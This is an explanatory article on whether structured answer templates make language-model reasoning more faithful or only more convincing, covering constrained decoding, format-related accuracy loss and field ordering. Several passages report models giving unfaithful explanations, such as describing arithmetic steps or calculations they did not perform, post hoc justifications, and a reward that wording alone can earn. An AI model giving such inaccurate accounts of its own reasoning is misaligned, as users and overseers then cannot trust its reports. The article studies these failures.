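# Structured reasoning templates for language-model answers: do they make the reasoning more faithful or only more convincing?

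## What a reasoning template is and what it is meant to show

A reasoning template is a fixed set of labelled parts, or *fields*, that a language model's answer must contain in a fixed order. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Without a template, the model gives a *free-form answer*, arranged in whatever way its training has made likely. A typical template has four fields: the answer, why it holds, how the model arrived at it, and how confident the model is. Templates are used in prompts for legal, medical and financial questions, in training models for mathematics, and in software that has to read a model's answer automatically. People who use them usually hope that the model will reason better and that someone else will be able to check the reasoning.

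An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user asks whether 3,599 is a prime number (a number that only 1 and the number itself divide) and requires the four fields. The model writes:

- What: Yes.
- Why: No smaller prime divides it.
- How: I tested every prime up to 53.
- Confidence: 95%.

The answer is wrong, because 59 × 61 = 3,599. The "why" entry is also false, as anyone can check with a calculator. The "how" entry, "I tested every prime up to 53", may be true. To establish that a number is prime, it is enough to try every prime up to its square root, since two factors cannot both be larger than the root. The square root of 3,599 is just under 60, so there are seventeen primes to try, from 2 to 59. None of the sixteen up to 53 divides 3,599, so a model that tested only those would have found no factor and stopped one prime too early. But the model may also have run no tests, and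 a reader can't tell which from the four fields. One wrong answer doesn't discredit the 95% figure, because it takes many answers to judge whether a model's stated confidence is accurate.

### Accurate, checkable, faithful, plausible

An answer is *accurate* if it is right. An entry is *checkable* if a reader or a program can test it without trusting the model. Stated reasons are *faithful* if they match what produced the answer, and *plausible* if a reader finds them convincing. The last two terms have been standard in research on explaining AI systems since Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) compared them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They pointed out that an explanation can have either property without the other, and called it dangerous to confuse the two.

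The four properties are easy to confuse because a good answer tends to have them all. An example is "No, because 59 × 61 = 3,599" from a model that worked out that product. But each property can also occur alone. The second column of the table below is an assumption about what happened inside the model, since we can't tell this from the text of an answer.

| Answer to "Is 3,599 prime?" | What produced it | Right answer | Checkable reason | Faithful reason | Plausible reason |
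|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, because the number has an unlucky shape." | Recall of 59 × 61 | yes | no | no | no |
| "Yes, because 59 × 61 is 3,601." | Resemblance to known primes | no | yes | no | no |
| "Yes, because it looks like other primes." | Resemblance to known primes | no | no | yes | no |
| "Yes, I ran the standard test with care." | Resemblance to known primes | no | no | no | yes |

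(The product in the second row is implausible because a number ending in 9 times a number ending in 1 must end in 9.)

Plausibility depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor sees its flaw. Similarly, a reader who remembers the square-root rule will question the 53 in the example, while one who has forgotten the rule will probably find the precise number reassuring.

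How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants. The factorisation 59 × 61 proves that 3,599 is not prime however the model found it, so a checkable reason is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the number is prime. Herrewijnen and colleagues lean towards this view when they recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, although they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Faithfulness becomes important when the reader cannot redo the check or wants to know what the model will do next time. If the model really does stop testing divisors at 53, its method works on composite numbers below 3,481 and fails at 3,481, which is 59 × 59. A reader can predict that failure only if the explanation describes the method the model actually uses.

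A language model can answer correctly but explain its answer unfaithfully. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the standard schoolbook method of carrying the 1. The answer is correct and the explanation is plausible, but the explanation does not describe the computation they traced. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums on its own.

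The same researchers found that the model's written reasoning was faithful when it was asked for the square root of 0.64, because the intermediate step in the text matched one inside the model. But when asked for the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have run a calculation they could find no trace of. Their tools capture only a fraction of what a model computes, even on short prompts, so failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one.

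### How a model fills in a field

A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the question, the template and what it has written so far. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each token can therefore depend on the text before it, but not on text the model has yet to write.

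In the 3,599 template, the "what" field comes first. If nothing precedes the visible answer, the model writes "Yes" before it has written down any primes. The later fields are then likely to be a *post hoc justification*, meaning reasons composed for an answer that was already settled. This isn't certain, because one step of computation can prepare for later words. In the same study, Anthropic found that the model picked the rhyme for a line of verse before it began the line. A reason written after the answer may therefore have helped produce the answer.

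*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published parallel to the example. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, 500 primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and asked whether each was prime, so the right answer was always yes. Two further sets of 500 questions concerned US senators and flight connections. Across the three sets, GPT-4 opened with Yes or No about 96% of the time and ChatGPT about 98%, and wrong answers were always followed by an explanation. GPT-4 declared 9,677 not prime and gave its factorisation as 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers put such false claims back to the same model in a fresh session, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%, so a gap in knowledge cannot explain most of these errors. The researchers hypothesise that once a model has written its opening word,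 it continues in a way that fits it. They had picked questions that they expected no model of this kind to answer in one step, and the two models date from 2023 and had no room to work before the first visible word, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The hypothesised mechanism still applies wherever a model gives an answer before its working.

One remedy is to let the model write out its working before the answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. A template can give this working its own field. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) includes an example that asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger and puts a list of reasoning steps before the answer field. Many recent models instead use *hidden thinking*, a separate stretch of reasoning that comes before the visible answer and that users may not see in full. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni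 and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares hidden thinking to a scratchpad.

The same visible answer about 3,599 could follow from different hidden thinking. The model may have divided by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 53 in its hidden thinking and then stopped. The "how" field would then be a faithful report, and a useful one, because it would show that the model never tried 59. Or the hidden thinking may have been empty, and the "how" field may contain only the sort of sentence that usually follows a claim about primes.

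### Three ways to impose the format

The simplest way to get a model to fill in a template is to ask for it in the prompt. The model may comply, or it may drop a field or add a paragraph of its own. Such changes will hardly bother a person reading the answer, but they may well crash a program that needs a number in the fourth field.

Developers can control the format of a model's answer with settings in the API, the interface through which their software calls the model. *JSON mode* makes the model answer in JSON, a standard notation for labelled data, but does not guarantee the right labels. In *function calling*, the developer describes a function, such as a database query, and the model writes its inputs. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, recommends a stricter setting over JSON mode wherever possible. With this setting, the developer supplies a schema (a formal list of the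 fields and what each may hold), and the output must match it.

Behind that stricter setting is *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required format. *AdapTrack* (2025), a paper on constraining a model without distorting its output, gives the formula, which in a simpler notation reads:

$$P_{\text{con}}(w \mid h) = \frac{P(w \mid h) \cdot v(w)}{\sum_{u} P(u \mid h) \cdot v(u)}$$

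Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $h$ is everything before it, and $P$ is the model's own probability. The factor $v(w)$ is 1 if the format allows $w$ at this point and 0 if it does not. The denominator sums over every token $u$ in the vocabulary, which gives the total probability of the allowed tokens. Dividing by this total makes their probabilities sum to 1 again.

As an invented example, suppose the "what" field may hold only Yes or No, and at this point the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "Let" (the start of "Let me check the divisors"), 0.24 to "Yes", 0.06 to "No" and 0.10 to everything else. The constraint sets the probabilities of "Let" and everything else to zero, which raises "Yes" to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8 and "No" to 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. A constraint can therefore change more than the layout. Here it rules out the most probable continuation, in which the model would have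 started to check the divisors.

Enforcing a format can also distort the probabilities of the permitted answers, because the decoder applies the rule one token at a time without weighing how many valid answers could follow each choice. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns equal probability to strings of 0s and 1s, and a format that permits seventeen of them, of which only 00000 begins with 0. Each permitted string should appear one time in seventeen. But at the first step both digits are allowed and equally probable, and after a 0 only 0s can follow, so the constrained model produces 00000 half the time. Lee and colleagues, among others, have separately measured how much accuracy is lost in practice when a format is enforced rather than merely requested.

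Constrained decoding makes answers follow the required format. In OpenAI's own 2024 test of complicated schemas, GPT-4 matched fewer than 40% of them. A newer model trained on schemas matched 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values inside a valid answer can still be wrong, for instance a step in an equation. Similarly, a decoder can guarantee that a confidence field holds a number between 0 and 100, but not that the number is right.

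### Where templates come from, and what people expect of them

Reasoning templates were adopted partly because programs need fields they can find. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) name two older models from the professions. Lawyers learn CREAC (conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis, conclusion), in which the writer states the result, sets out and explains the legal rule, applies it to the facts and restates the result. The US military teaches "bottom line up front", or BLUF, which businesses have widely adopted.

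Both patterns are ways of defending a conclusion. Qian and colleagues draw on a distinction from legal theory between the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an answer) and the context of justification (how they defend it). They place their own template in the context of justification and compare it to a published proof, which may look nothing like how the mathematician found the result. That difference doesn't weaken the proof, because readers can check it. The what/why/how/confidence template is less clear about its purpose. Its "why" field asks for a justification, while its "how" field asks about discovery. Readers can check only the justification, but they may trust both equally when they see them side by side.

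Templates are intended to make a model do the reasoning by requiring it to write out each part. In *ReFIne*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained small mathematical models on one such template and explain the purpose of each field. The model restates the problem, so that it is less likely to drift to a different one. It lists the facts, so that every premise is explicit, and then writes a plan that readers can follow. After the derivation and the answer, it writes a short audit with a confidence score from 0 to 10, which should help users decide whether to trust the result. The 3,599 case gives some support to the idea that templates can work this way. If the template had required the remainder for every prime up to the square root, the model would have had to write either a 0 next to 59 or a false remainder that a reader could catch with a calculator.

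The worry is that a model can fill in a template without doing the reasoning it describes, because it has learned from many finished explanations and can produce similar wording. Even training meant to prevent this can reward the wording. Sun and colleagues used a reward with four equally weighted parts. One part rewards the model for referring back to its earlier fields, measured by looking for the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" in the derivation. A model can therefore earn this part without using the earlier fields, although the other three parts reward correct answers, complete fields and appropriate confidence scores. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the broader concern that demand for explanations that users find agreeable may push models towards plausible reasons at the expense of faithful ones.

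Qian and colleagues score explanations by their form. One of their measures gives full marks if the answer appears in both the first and the last 200 characters. The 3,599 answer is shorter than 200 characters, so it would get full marks. They acknowledge that a response can do well on such measures and still contain factual errors. They expect a clear structure to help reviewers find those errors, but they also warn of "persuasive hallucinations", wrong answers that the structure makes more convincing. They left evaluation by human experts to future work.

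## What a required format costs in accuracy

A template can change how often a model gets the answer right. The *accuracy loss* from a format is a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy in the required format, on the same questions. If a model solves 80% of a set of problems with free-form answers and 75% in JSON, the loss is 5 percentage points. A negative loss means the format helped. Published results range from gains of more than 10 points to losses of more than 50, and much of that spread depends on how hard the task is and how much room the model has to reason.

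### The first measurements and the replies

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three kinds of reasoning problem: school maths word problems (the GSM8K set), joining the last letters of a list of names, and tracking objects as people swap them. The models answered either in plain text or in a template with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Scores generally fell as the format became stricter. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76% in plain text, 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, and 49% when the prompt named them. But in classification, where the model chooses from a fixed list, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

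Some of these losses have little to do with how well a model reasons inside a format. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reason, so it answered without working through the problem first. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on GSM8K when the prompt specified the JSON fields. But Tam and colleagues list parsing errors for 60% of its JSON answers on that task, so many may have been unreadable rather than wrong. Parsing errors don't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's losses, because almost all of its JSON answers parsed.

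In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied to Tam and colleagues on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. Kurt found that one of their JSON prompts instructed Llama 3 8B to use "the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON, while the plain-text prompt specified the layout. Kurt also objected to their use of another language model to pick out the final answers. One set of recorded plain-text answers scored 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with the language model and 61% with a looser search pattern. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B scored 1 to 4 points higher on all three tasks when Kurt enforced JSON. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so its 4-point lead amounts to six questions.

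Kurt's rerun leaves part of the dispute open, because on two of the tasks the "unstructured" prompts also asked for JSON. Those comparisons measure the effect of enforcing a format the model is already trying to follow, but not how asking for the format affects accuracy. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this and gave the free-form condition a plain layout. Llama 3 8B still lost almost no accuracy. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well either way on the maths and last-letter tasks, but when it had to track swapped objects, enforcing a schema lowered its score from 95% to 90% with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 93% to 66% with three. Castillo adjusted the prompts but could not close the gap. Bad prompts therefore explain much of the original result, but probably not all of it.

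### Separating the request from the decoder

A developer who asks for JSON and also enforces it has made two changes, and each may have its own cost. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the format cost splits like this:

$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{enforced}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}})}_{\text{cost of the request}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}})}_{\text{cost of the decoder}}$$

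The split works only if the prompt stays the same when the developer turns enforcement on. Lee and colleagues designed their experiment to compare the same prompt with and without enforcement. They tested four commercial models and six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning questions came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. In the main tests they turned hidden thinking off. They also gave credit for a right answer in a broken layout, so that the scores would measure reasoning rather than formatting.

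Qwen3-32B, one of their open-weight models, solved 84.4% of the problems in MATH-500 in free form. It solved 79.1% when the prompt described a JSON format and gave examples, and 74.6% with the same prompt and constrained decoding. The format request lowered accuracy by 5.3 points and constrained decoding lowered it by another 4.5, a total of 9.8 points, or 49 of the 500 problems.

In this example the two losses are nearly equal. Across the open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy more, by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested every combination of model, task, format and decoder setting for statistical significance. Of the 144 combinations, 72 showed a significant loss and 4 a significant gain, about as many gains as chance alone would produce at their threshold. Most of the losses were in mathematics and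 logic. They found few significant differences in science, but that test has only 198 questions, so a loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

Formatting errors can't explain the accuracy lost when a format is required. Constrained decoding raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%, yet accuracy fell slightly, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers were 61.5% accurate.

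Lee and colleagues suspect that requiring a format changes how much the model writes. In 71% of cases, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form answer to the same question. Right answers most often turned wrong where the length changed most, in either direction. This fits the idea that a model that reasons by writing skips steps when it writes less. But the link between length and errors is only a correlation, and they sampled each answer once with a setting that makes repeated runs differ, so some answers would have changed even without the format.

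The commercial models lost less accuracy. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of them, lost 5.2 points on average when asked for the format, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average. Their makers don't publish enough about the training to show why.

When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on the mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never did the calculation. It handled enforced JSON well, so the researchers think its training in structured output focused on JSON.

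A template can also make a model do work it would otherwise skip. Olmo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the logic puzzles with a bare guess when no format was required, and a required reasoning field prevented this. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast also did better on these puzzles with a template, by as much as 13 points in some formats. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of the puzzles solved only with the template and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. But neither GPT-5.4 nano nor Grok 4.1 Fast improved in the same way on mathematics or science.

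### Why another study blames the decoder

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that asking for JSON reduces accuracy very little and the loss comes from enforcing it. The evidence comes from three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each and thinking turned off. The table puts these results next to two from Lee and colleagues, using their prompt with both a format description and examples. All figures are accuracy losses for JSON, so a negative figure is a gain.

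| Model and task | Free-form | Requested | Enforced | Cost of request | Cost of decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K (Verma) | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K (Verma) | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | −5.7 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (Verma) | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 3.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues) | 84.0% | 72.5% | 67.3% | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 (Lee and colleagues) | 84.4% | 79.1% | 74.6% | 5.3 | 4.5 |

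Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON raised its score on school problems by 4.2 points and lowered it on competition problems by 11.5 points. The difficulty of the problems is a likely reason for the difference, though the prompts also differed and may explain part of it. A school problem needs only a few lines of working, which fit easily into a JSON field.

Part of the gain on GSM8K may also come from scoring, because a program can find the answer in a JSON field more reliably than at the end of a paragraph. Elsewhere in the same book, Verma scores one fixed set of GSM8K answers with three extraction rules and gets accuracies from 55% to 90%.

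The 25-point accuracy loss for Llama 3.1 8B with the decoder is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues didn't test that model, and their average loss of 1.6 points across six others doesn't rule out a large loss in this one. Yet Kurt and Castillo found no appreciable loss on the same task with its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, when their prompts matched the enforced schema. Verma has not released the code or the raw answers, so readers can't check whether the prompt matched the schema here.

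*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that enforcing a format should do no harm if the prompt asks for exactly the format that the decoder allows, because the decoder then removes only invalid answers. In its experiments, enforced answers consistently scored higher than unenforced ones under matched prompts, although reasoning inside JSON could still do worse than free-form reasoning. The scoring rule matters to this result. If an evaluation accepts only the expected format, an unenforced answer with a missing bracket gets no credit, and enforcement can prevent that error. Lee and colleagues had already given credit for such answers, so enforcement had little room to improve their scores. The theoretical argument is also incomplete, because blocking tokens one at a time can change which valid answer a model gives, as the strings of 0s and 1s showed.

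Hidden thinking can make a required format look better or worse than it is. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored 27% in free form, although it normally scores about 92% on GSM8K, because thinking was still on and the model reached its token limit before answering. Almost any format would have looked good compared with that baseline.

### How much the form demands

The templates described so far had few fields, but Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used a much longer one. Its 1,774-character instructions required the model to restate the problem, classify it, list the known values, predict common mistakes, verify every step and suggest another method. On 100 hard competition problems, this template lowered accuracy by 12.2 points for GPT-4o, 28.0 for GPT-4o-mini and 36.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

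The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Fan had limited its answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of them hit the limit while the model was still filling in the form. With the 8,192-token limit that Lee and colleagues used, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. A smaller form removed the loss. The table shows how accuracy changed with the size of the form in a separate set of runs.

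| What the prompt required | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with an answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with reasoning and an answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with an approach, steps and an answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| The full form | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

The three models lost almost no accuracy when the form had one free-text field for reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the form had no such field, and all three did badly when they had to divide their reasoning among many fields. The token limit can't explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, because none of its answers hit the limit, and quadrupling it raised the model's score on the full form only from 34% to 36%. Fan's explanation is that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names competes with solving the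 problem. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because the larger forms also had longer instructions and required more content.

Fan tried to separate the effect of the content from that of the notation by asking for the same information under plain headings. GPT-4o-mini scored 62% in free form, 54% with the headings and 34% in JSON. Plain headings in a fixed order are also a template, but they lowered its score by only 8 points, while JSON lowered it by another 20. The comparison is less useful for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the token limit cut off many of its JSON answers. With the higher limit, it scored 84% in JSON, above the 81% it had scored with headings.

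Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to follow a format without losing accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to support this, since it scored about 89% in every condition of the main runs. But when Fan later repeated the full form, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. Because only the longest form was affected, it is hard to tell whether the service or the format caused the drop, so these results are weak evidence that formats don't make strong models less accurate.

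The largest loss came from function calling. When Fan required GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer as the input to a function, accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The model wrote only the function's inputs, with no working before them. When Fan let the model choose whether to call the function, it did so for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The forced setting shows the effect of keeping a model from writing out its reasoning, which a developer could also do without JSON.

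### Answering first and formatting afterwards

If accuracy drops because the model has to reason and format at the same time, a developer can avoid the loss by separating the two. The model answers in free form, and a second call converts the answer into the template. Tam and colleagues had already found that this two-step method scored nearly the same as plain text for most of their models. Lee and colleagues tested it on a larger scale. In 72 comparisons with filling in the template directly, the two-step method significantly raised accuracy in 42 and significantly lowered it in 2. Qwen3-32B solved 85.4% of the MATH-500 problems this way, up from 74.6% with enforced JSON.

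That is slightly more than the 84.4% it solved in free form. A perfect copy could not solve more problems than the original, so either the scoring missed some free-form answers or the model corrected some mistakes during the conversion. Lee and colleagues showed the model the task again in the second call, so it could have made corrections. The reasoning field of a converted answer is therefore a rewritten version of the working, and it is worth keeping the free-form text as well to see how the model reached its answer.

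Hidden thinking separates solving the problem from formatting the answer within a single call. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 93.7% of the MATH-500 problems in free form and 93.6% with enforced JSON. But thinking was less dependable than a second call. Results were significantly worse with thinking in 11 of the 72 comparisons, 8 of them on logic puzzles. Thinking also failed to help with writing. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write directly in LaTeX, another language model scored the prose 4 to 16 points lower out of 100, even after the researchers had removed the LaTeX commands. Converting finished text to LaTeX recovered much of that loss for most of the models, while thinking sometimes increased it.

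A prompt can also ask the model to reason freely and then fill in the template, all in one visible answer. In Fan's test, this recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. But the template in that prompt had only three main fields, and Fan compared it with the full form. Some of the recovery may therefore come from the smaller template, since a small template had reduced these models' accuracy only slightly.

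The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens and makes the user wait longer, so it may not be worth making for a model that loses no accuracy by using the template directly.

### Which models the results cover

Most of the evidence concerns small or older models. The largest open-weight model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and all four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested were low-cost versions, so the results provide little evidence about the most capable systems.

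The strongest model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 4.7, which Fan tested on 133 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solved 96.2% in free form and 91.0% with the full JSON form. It got 10 problems right only in free form and 3 right only in JSON, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.09). Opus 4.7 also lost 4 points on graduate-level science questions. Together, the two results are significant at the usual threshold, but Fan decided to combine them only after seeing the data. With extended thinking on, the loss on the AIME problems shrank to 2.3 points.

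None of these studies includes the most capable models available in October 2026. Developers can measure the loss of accuracy for such a model by running the same questions in free form, with the template requested, and with the template enforced. The questions have to be hard enough that the model gets a fair number wrong. In Fan's tests, formats made little difference where a model scored above 90% in free form. A very hard set, on which Opus 4.7 solved only 29% of the problems, also showed no effect. Fan found no public mathematics test on which Opus 4.7 scores between 50% and 70%, where the largest losses should appear.

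## Whether the answer or the reasons should come first

A template can put the reasons before the answer (*reasons-first*) or after it (*answer-first*). Because a model writes from left to right, the order determines what each field can depend on. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the reasons and $a$ the answer, the probability of a complete response is

$$\underbrace{P(r \mid q)\cdot P(a \mid q, r)}_{\text{reasons-first}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{P(a \mid q)\cdot P(r \mid q, a)}_{\text{answer-first}}$$

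If a model writes its reasons before its answer, different reasons can lead to a different answer. Reasons written afterward can support or contradict the answer but can't change it.

A model that uses hidden thinking may settle on an answer before it writes the first visible field. An answer at the top of the template can then be based on real reasoning, and a "why" field above the answer can still be a post hoc justification. Even without hidden thinking, a model may lean towards an answer before it has written any reasons. The order of the visible fields therefore shows which fields could have influenced the answer, but not whether they did.

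### Swapping the order on the same questions

The simplest experiment has a model answer the same questions twice, once giving its reasons first and once giving the answer first. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved about 23% of the problems when it had to write the answer first. It did much better with reasons first, solving either about 90% or about 70%. The exact score is unclear because the paper gives the loss as 67% but describes that figure both as a gap in percentage points and as a relative drop.

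They then compared Qwen with LLaDA, a *diffusion language model*. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them at every step, and keeps the predictions it is most confident about. It can therefore fill in a later field before an earlier one. LLaDA solved about 55% of the problems in either order.

To see why, Yu and colleagues recorded when LLaDA settled its answers to a set of arithmetic puzzles. Each response took 256 steps, and the prompt put the answer before the working. LLaDA settled its answers to simple additions after about 10 steps on average and to nested formulas after about 203, by which time it had filled in much of the working further down. When the researchers made it fill the blanks from left to right, it settled the nested answers at about step 13. This suggests that the damage comes from fixing the answer before the working exists, and that the answer's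 position on the page matters only because most models write in page order.

*Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) reports that diffusion models also sometimes finalize the answer before finishing the reasoning that appears above it. Delaying the answer field raised accuracy in all three models in the paper's controlled test.

### The car wash question

It is easy to see what the working contributes in maths, but a template can also help when there is nothing to calculate. One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but several well-known assistants recommended walking.

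Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with a distance of 100 metres. The STAR template, which came from job-interview advice, has four parts: situation, task, action and result. Jo ran each version of the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's question) 20 times.

| Contents of the system prompt | Replies that recommended driving |
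|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and facts about the user and the car | 6 of 20 |
| The role and the STAR template | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the template and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and retrieved background | 20 of 20 |

Giving the model the facts, including that the car was parked in the user's driveway, helped much less than making it fill in the four fields. The fields added no information about the car.

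The "task" field seems to have made the difference. In all 17 correct replies, it was about getting the car to the car wash. In the 3 wrong ones, it was about getting the person there. Splitting the replies by what the model wrote in this field gives

$$P(\text{drive}) = \underbrace{\tfrac{17}{20}}_{\text{task: the car}} \times 1 \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{3}{20}}_{\text{task: the person}} \times 0 \;=\; 0.85$$

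Jo concludes that the model had the relevant knowledge all along and that the field made it write the knowledge down before answering. The counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that was already likely to answer "drive" and filled in the field to match. Telling the two apart would require changing the text of the field and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Li Auto tested a model that steers a vehicle. They replaced the model's own reasoning with an incorrect version and left the camera image unchanged. The model's navigation F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, fell from 72% to 12%. Reasons that come before a decision can therefore control it, at least in a model trained to reason before acting.

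A model may write down the relevant fact and still not use it. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave twelve models 1,145 questions with a hidden impossibility, such as a plan to fuel an electric car at a petrol station. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the plan on 44% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 13.5%. The researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed, so these percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

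It is also unclear what 17 correct replies out of 20 prove. A model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car must be there, or because the template biases it toward the more cautious option. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that only a control question can separate these explanations. For example, if the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the right answer is to walk. On 100 such pairs of questions, ten models chose the cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials where nothing required it, compared with about 10% for human raters. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a test without matched controls, but did not make it better at telling the paired cases apart. Jo asked no control question, so the template's effect on one remains unknown.

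### The same template in a longer prompt

Jo develops InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, and its system prompt also contains the STAR template. When the program answered "walk", Jo ran a second experiment, this time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model correctly recommended driving in all 20 trials, and then in all 100 trials of a larger run. With the same template inside InterviewMate's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

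Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, attributes the error to the order. Jo argues that the long prompt favoured giving the conclusion first, so the model committed to an answer before the template led it to consider the car. The best example is a reply from a separate manual test, which opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the template's four parts, stated that the user has to drive the car there because it is getting washed, and ended by advising the user to drive. The reasoning was good enough to correct the answer, but it came after the reply had already given the wrong one.

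This reply shows that the problem can occur, but not that order caused the failures in the main experiment. In the condition with no correct replies, none of the 20 mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If the model had only put its conclusion too early, at least some of its later reasoning should have mentioned the car, as it did in the manual test. It seems more likely that the model skipped the reasoning or cut it short. The long prompt set a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which left little room for four fields, and also required the model to speak as a job candidate.

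The prompt that Jo prints contains no direct instruction to put the conclusion first. The closest is "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which someone could follow while still reasoning before answering. Results for the other user profile were more mixed. Seven of its 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be there, but only two of those also counted as recommending driving. Some of the other five may have contradicted themselves, as the manual reply did.

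To isolate the effect of order, Jo would have needed to keep the long prompt and change only which field came first. Both studies also rest on one question, one author and one family of models, with 20 trials in most conditions. The setting Jo used for randomness disabled thinking in the second study. The studies show that a template can work alone but fail inside a longer prompt, which is useful to know when testing a template separately from the software that will contain it. They provide weaker evidence about why it fails.

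### A conclusion-first template that beat chain of thought

Qian and colleagues argue for the opposite order and support it with a larger experiment. In their four-section template, SEF (Structured Explainability Framework), the model previews its answer, lists two or three key facts, analyses them, and writes a conclusion that ends with "My answer is" and a yes or no. They tested it on 1,618 yes/no questions with four open-weight models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over four tasks, SEF scored 83.9%, compared with 78.6% for a chain of thought and 80.9% for an answer without explanation.

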